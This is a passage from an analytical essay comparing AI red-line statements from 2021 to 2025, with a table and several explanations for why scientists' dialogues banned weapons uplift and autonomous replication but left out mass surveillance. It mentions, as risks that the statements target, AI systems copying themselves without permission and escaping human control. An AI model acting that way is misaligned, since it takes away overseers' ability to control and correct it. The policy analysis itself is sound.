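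Guterres repeated his request on 23 November in Barbados, at the close of a special summit on AI safety, and gave governments a year to develop the framework. Meeting that timetable would mean finishing almost a year after the Global Call's deadline and after Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urges investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also reports that participants wanted an international initiative to keep advanced models under human control, but it does not mention surveillance.

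The accounts of the other meetings also give no sign that any of their texts prohibits mass surveillance. These accounts are short, and reporters could have left out a phrase on privacy or surveillance. But a new international ban on mass surveillance would have been news, especially in the year of the Anthropic dispute.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, gave parliamentarians a similar list of priorities. Its material on extreme AI risks cites the Global Call and lists four main areas of concern, which it attributes to independent expert assessments: cyberattacks, including risks to nuclear command; help for non-experts who want biological or chemical weapons; manipulation that could undermine democracy; and loss of human control. The material does not mention that the Global Call's organisers had also proposed a ban on mass surveillance.

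There was more progress on autonomous weapons than on any of the campaign's other examples. In late September, ministers and UN officials met in New York and called for negotiations on a binding treaty. Six governments, the UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross, The Elders and the Future of Life Institute sponsored the event, according to the institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 21 November, governments at an arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the rules and that governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding.

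That agreement took 13 years of discussion and relied on an existing UN forum on conventional weapons. Chemical weapons also have a forum, and the body that oversees their ban began listing possible misuses of AI in March 2026. No comparable body inspects governments' surveillance programmes. AI safety and human rights advocates worked together on autonomous weapons, but no alliance of similar weight asked governments for a treaty on mass surveillance.

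The last meeting on the Athens participants' list of opportunities for 2026 is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. The United States is the host, so a red line on surveillance would need the support of the government that had blacklisted Anthropic.

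## The statements side by side, and explanations for the pattern

Fourteen texts from 2023 to 2025 set out what their authors feared from AI or wanted to prohibit. The table also includes two human rights texts from 2021 to show what governments and campaigners had already asked for. One of the fourteen, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), is a research paper rather than an appeal, but several of its authors also signed the scientists' statements. The Global Call has two rows because only one of its two texts has signatories.

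| Statement | Date | Type | Weapons uplift | Autonomous replication | Mass surveillance | Where surveillance stands | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | Nov 2021 | Intergovernmental | No | No | Yes | Adopted text | Rights |
| 114 organisations | Nov 2021 | Rights campaign | No | No | By technology | List of demands | Rights |
| Pause letter | Mar 2023 | Open letter | No | No | No | – | – |
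| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Open letter | No | No | No | – | – |
| IDAIS, Oxford | Oct 2023 | Scientists' dialogue | Warning | No | No | – | – |
| Bengio and colleagues | Oct 2023 | Research paper | Ability to audit for | Ability to audit for | "Pervasive surveillance" | Background harm | None |
| IDAIS, Beijing | Mar 2024 | Scientists' dialogue | Red line | Red line | No | – | – |
| Amnesty International | Apr 2024 | Rights group | No | No | Yes | List of demands | Rights |
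| IDAIS, Venice | Sep 2024 | Scientists' dialogue | By reference to Beijing | By reference to Beijing | No | – | – |
| World Economic Forum | Mar 2025 | Expert article | Example | Example | Only "unauthorized" monitoring by AI systems | List of examples | None |
| IDAIS, Shanghai | Jul 2025 | Scientists' dialogue | Not in organisers' summary | Not in organisers' summary | Not in organisers' summary | – | – |
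| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Jul 2025 | Framework for developers | Yes | Yes | No | – | – |
| Rome appeal | Sep 2025 | Experts' appeal | No | No | If "unwarranted" | Signed text | Rights |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, signed text | Sep 2025 | Campaign | Only as "engineered pandemics" | No | No | – | – |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, answers | Sep 2025 | Campaign | Example | Example | Example | Supporting material | Existing agreement |
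| Statement on Superintelligence | Oct 2025 | Open letter | No | No | No | – | – |
| Athens Roundtable | Dec 2025 | Expert workshop | Proposed ban | Unacceptable risk | Political surveillance | Participants' proposals | Rights |

The scientists' dialogues covered weapons and replication but never surveillance, while the rights groups covered surveillance but never weapons or replication. In September 2025, AI safety advocates joined in proposing limits on mass surveillance for the first time. Only the Global Call's answers and the Athens Roundtable then included it alongside both weapons and replication. The lock-in argument appears in none of the texts.

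Few drafters have explained why they included surveillance or left it out, so the best available way to test an explanation is to check whether it predicts which texts include surveillance.

### Red lines as limits on AI systems

Drafters may have thought of a red line as a limit on what an AI system does, not on what a government does with it. If so, lists of AI behaviours should omit state surveillance, whoever wrote them, and lists that also cover uses should include it.

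Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum set out three criteria for a workable red line. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable. Violations should cause severe harm and clearly breach social norms. The line should apply consistently across contexts, places and times.

A ban on self-replication does well on all three criteria. Engineers can check whether a system has copied itself, and the answer doesn't depend on the country. A ban on mass surveillance does badly on the first and third, because officials can argue about how many people make a "mass" and countries' laws on monitoring differ. It does better on the second, at least in the abstract, because most people object to a government that watches everyone, though many of them accept cameras in railway stations.

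However, the contributors did not use their criteria to exclude anything. They admitted that advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define and that countries disagree about what counts as defamation or discrimination, but they listed all three anyway. A drafter could likewise have acknowledged the difficulties with surveillance and still listed it.

The contributors added a condition that gives a stronger reason to leave out surveillance. They wrote that a red line can improve safety engineering only if it is difficult to comply with, and that a simple filter on a system's output should not be enough. A law that forbids a ministry from monitoring the public gives engineers no such problem to solve. People who want red lines mainly to make developers build safer systems therefore have little reason to include one that only governments can obey.

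The article also shows that its contributors had thought about limits on surveillance, since it gives the EU's rules on AI video surveillance as its example of a restriction on use. Their own list, however, covers only behaviours. None of the nine contributors gave a mainland Chinese affiliation, so a need for Chinese consent does not explain why the list omits state surveillance.

Bengio and colleagues made a similar division within one paper. They named pervasive surveillance among the harms AI could do to society, but left it off their later list of dangerous abilities that outside auditors should look for in a model: copying itself, persuading people on a large scale, breaking into computers, developing weapons and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. They included persuasion even though its danger also depends on who uses it. This may be because testers can compare a model's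 persuasiveness with a person's, whereas surveillance needs no unusual ability that they could test for.

The focus on AI systems also explains the Chinese framework of July 2025, which addressed developers. It does not explain the pause letter, in which the first risk listed was propaganda, something people do with AI. It only partly explains the Beijing list, whose red line on weapons limits the help AI may give people. It also does not explain why the scientists preferred to write about behaviours.

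### Subjects on which rival governments could agree

One possible explanation is that when a text needed both Chinese and Western approval, the scientists named dangers that worried both Beijing and Washington and avoided any on which either government might feel accused.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared what the American and Chinese governments and companies from both countries had written about AI. In April 2024, a month after the Beijing meeting, they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents. They took 430 passages from these, sorted them by the risk or governance approach each discussed, and graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak.

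Of eight risks, only privacy had weak overlap. Dangerous capabilities, a category that includes weapons and self-replication, had moderate overlap, but agreement on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was "quite strong". A scientist using these grades to choose subjects for a joint statement would have picked weapons and avoided privacy.

The privacy grade is poor evidence about surveillance, though. The category covers the unauthorised use or disclosure of personal information in an AI system's inputs or outputs, and the study has no category for governments that monitor their people. Siddiqui and colleagues discussed only the risks with strong or moderate overlap, so they did not explain what the two sides disagreed about. They also left out international declarations, such as the UNESCO text that China had adopted, and acknowledged that they might have missed common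 ground in neighbouring fields, for example in China's Personal Information Protection Law. The two countries may therefore be closer on privacy than the grade suggests.

Self-replication fits the theory less well than weapons do. The study found some concern about it in China but much more discussion in the United States, yet the Beijing signatories put it first on their list. Even on weapons, official Chinese concern wavered. A standards committee mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard, then removed the reference in a later draft. The signatories were evidently willing to go beyond what both governments had written down.

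Perhaps more importantly, no government had a policy of letting AI systems copy themselves without permission, so a red line against self-copying was not an accusation against anyone. Several governments, including China's and America's, did have large surveillance programmes to defend.

Advice to organisers supports this reading. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) recommended that meetings of Chinese and American experts concentrate on AI that fails to do what its designers intend, because participants who tried to cover every harm from AI could discuss each one only superficially. It advised organisers to avoid appearing biased for or against either country, and said they could ask participants to set aside wider disagreements, such as those about the two countries' roles in the world. It also warned that Chinese participants' ties to their government might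 limit what they could say.

The guide came out on 31 October 2023, the same day as the Oxford statement. One of its three authors, Fynn Heide, signed that statement and is listed as the press contact in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). He went on to run the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues. A red line on surveillance would have gone against much of the guide's advice. But the guide describes how to run a meeting and does not record one, and its authors admitted they had little experience with such dialogues. The Beijing signatories also went beyond the guide's recommended scope by including help with weapons, which is a misuse problem.

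Later work at the Safe AI Forum continued the search for common ground. MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, a page for aspiring AI safety researchers, offers projects on finding "other possible topics for coordination between China and the West". Siddiqui works at the forum and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. His study recommended that the two governments discuss how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors, since both would fear hackers outside any government's control. A year later, the signatories of the London statement, which Tsinghua AIR reproduced, asked states to recognise a "common threat" from such actors.

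Other researchers have also looked for subjects on which rivals could cooperate. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) assesses four areas of safety research by the risks rivals would run by working on them together. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reviews joint statements by people from the two countries, and its examples on safety and security concern misuse, loss of control and funding for safety research. The search for shared subjects is thus well documented, but it is an inference that anyone dropped surveillance because of it.

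The Chinese participants had influence at home to protect. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying became leading figures in a body that represents China in international talks on AI safety. All three have close connections to the government, and Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Academics in China often carry policy ideas to the country's leaders, so publicly attacking state surveillance might have lost them their access to the leadership. But no known published account describes any of the three objecting to a surveillance clause. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, the dangers that prominent Chinese experts raised in public were ones the dialogues had also covered. According to Concordia AI, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned of weapons misuse, and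 Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned of losing control of systems that improve themselves.

Several Chinese participants had put their names to the warning about surveillance in the paper by Bengio and colleagues, so the subject was not taboo. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit of November 2023, and Siddiqui and colleagues describe the declaration as acknowledging risks to human rights and privacy. Some of the same scientists later signed the Global Call, but it mentioned a surveillance ban only as an example, which did not commit them to one. No Chinese scientist in the dialogues is known to have personally signed a prohibition on mass surveillance. They may have been freer to call it a harm than to demand that governments stop.

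A need for Chinese consent may have kept surveillance out of the dialogues, but it cannot explain the whole pattern. The open letters of 2023 are the hardest cases to explain this way. Guest and colleagues note that both had some signatories in China, whose support the organisers probably welcomed. But the organisers did not need Chinese approval for the wording, and they still left out surveillance.

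### Words that would widen the coalition

The Global Call for AI Red Lines describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Its organisers have said that they chose words to attract signatories, and they left out "extinction" for that reason. One commenter on the LessWrong announcement, *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, liked the lack of detail because it left negotiators free to decide where to draw the lines.

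Digital rights campaigners would welcome a ban on surveillance, but a former security official or a scientist at a state institute might hesitate to sign a statement that included one. If drafters were thinking about their coalition, the same people should include surveillance in some statements and omit it from others, depending on who else was signing. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Tegmark fit this pattern in 2025. In July they signed the Shanghai statement, which omits surveillance, and by September they had helped to write the Rome appeal, which has a clause on it.

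The coalition explanation also fits the signed text of the Global Call, which names no specific red lines. It fits the Future of Life Institute less well, because the institute sought support across the political spectrum but did not ask for a surveillance ban, even though Tegmark himself thought such a ban was popular.

This explanation is hard to test because it can fit almost any text. If a statement names surveillance, one can say its organisers wanted to attract rights campaigners, and if it doesn't, that they wanted to attract someone else. A test is possible only when an organiser reports whom a word would have driven away. Segerie did so for "extinction", but nobody is known to have given a similar account of surveillance. The evidence that organisers chose words to suit their coalition therefore covers one word in one campaign, and the explanation remains a plausible guess about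 the rest.

### Surveillance left to human rights law

AI safety advocates may have been content to leave surveillance to the lawyers and campaigners who had worked on it for many years. Tech Policy Press calls the protection of fundamental rights a good starting point for AI prohibitions, and GPD presents limits on biometric mass surveillance as something international bodies and civil society already agree on. A division of labour would explain why, in the table, Amnesty International and the 114 organisations did not mention weapons uplift or replication, and the dialogues did not mention surveillance.

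Scientists who were deliberately leaving surveillance to human rights law might have been expected to mention that law, but the Oxford and Beijing statements do not refer to human rights. The best documented case of such a division of labour came in 2026, in a different kind of text, when Bengio's international report dropped privacy and bias, partly to complement assessments by other bodies.

Existing law is also a weak reason for leaving a topic out. The Beijing signatories cited weapons treaties in their red line, and the Global Call's organisers took UNESCO's recommendation as a reason to include surveillance. Unlike the treaties, that recommendation is not binding, so the legal need for a new rule was greater for surveillance than for weapons.

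Bengio and colleagues rejected a choice between present and future harms, writing that it was vital to address both and that the two often have similar causes and solutions. Their proposals were less balanced, since none would limit government surveillance. The two camps did divide the subject between them in practice, but they could have done so out of habit and expertise, without anyone deciding on it.

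### Surveillance as a protection

Bostrom has argued that survival might one day require monitoring everyone, which gives some safety thinkers a reason to resist an absolute ban. If that reasoning had influenced the statements, they might contain exceptions for monitoring that prevents catastrophes, or drafters might have debated the point in public. No such exception or debate is known.

The scientists' dialogues asked for monitoring of AI systems and their users, not of whole populations. The Rome appeal forbids only "unwarranted" mass surveillance, and the World Economic Forum contributors forbade only "unauthorized" monitoring. Both words would allow the kind of policing Bostrom described if a government approved it, but they would also allow ordinary police work, which is a likelier reason for including them.

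Some writers on existential risk had taken the opposite view before any of these statements appeared. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) considers how existing and near-term AI could make an existential catastrophe more likely. It warns that surveillance technology is developing faster than the ethical and legal rules for it, which raises the possibility of an Orwellian autocracy. It adds that even democracies with strong courts often fail to protect rights in their surveillance programmes. Governments can also buy from private companies surveillance that would be considered illegal if the state carried it out itself.

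Several people close to the statements, including Hendrycks and Ord, had also warned of lasting tyranny. A drafter who privately agreed with Bostrom might have kept quiet, since few would sign an appeal that defended mass surveillance. Even so, this explanation has the least evidence, and the pattern in the table can be explained without it.

### A small group of signatories

Fourteen texts are too few for statistics, and the same people were behind many of them. Bengio and Russell each advised on, signed or co-wrote at least nine. Six people signed all four dialogue statements of 2023–2025, according to IDAIS's published lists: Bengio, Russell, Yao, Hadfield, Heide and Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI. At least ten of the 24 Beijing signatories also signed the Global Call. The omission of surveillance from all four dialogue statements is therefore closer to one group's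 repeated choice than to four independent decisions.

Many of the same people backed the different statements, so the occasion for each statement probably accounts for more of the differences than personal opinions do. Russell, for example, put his name to a statement with a narrow line on surveillance in March 2025, one apparently with no such line in July, and one with a broader line in September.

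It is harder to tell which feature of the dialogues mattered. At every one, the signatories included Chinese scientists, the organisers wanted to prevent catastrophes, and the discussion centred on dangerous abilities of AI systems. Any of these could have kept surveillance out of the statements, and they may have reinforced one another. A statement by Chinese and Western scientists about how governments use AI would help to show which mattered, but the dialogues have not produced one.

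Drafts and minutes could also show whether anyone in Beijing proposed a red line on surveillance, and who objected. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to keep who said what confidential so that participants could speak freely. When organisers follow that advice, outsiders can't see the evidence that would best explain an omission.
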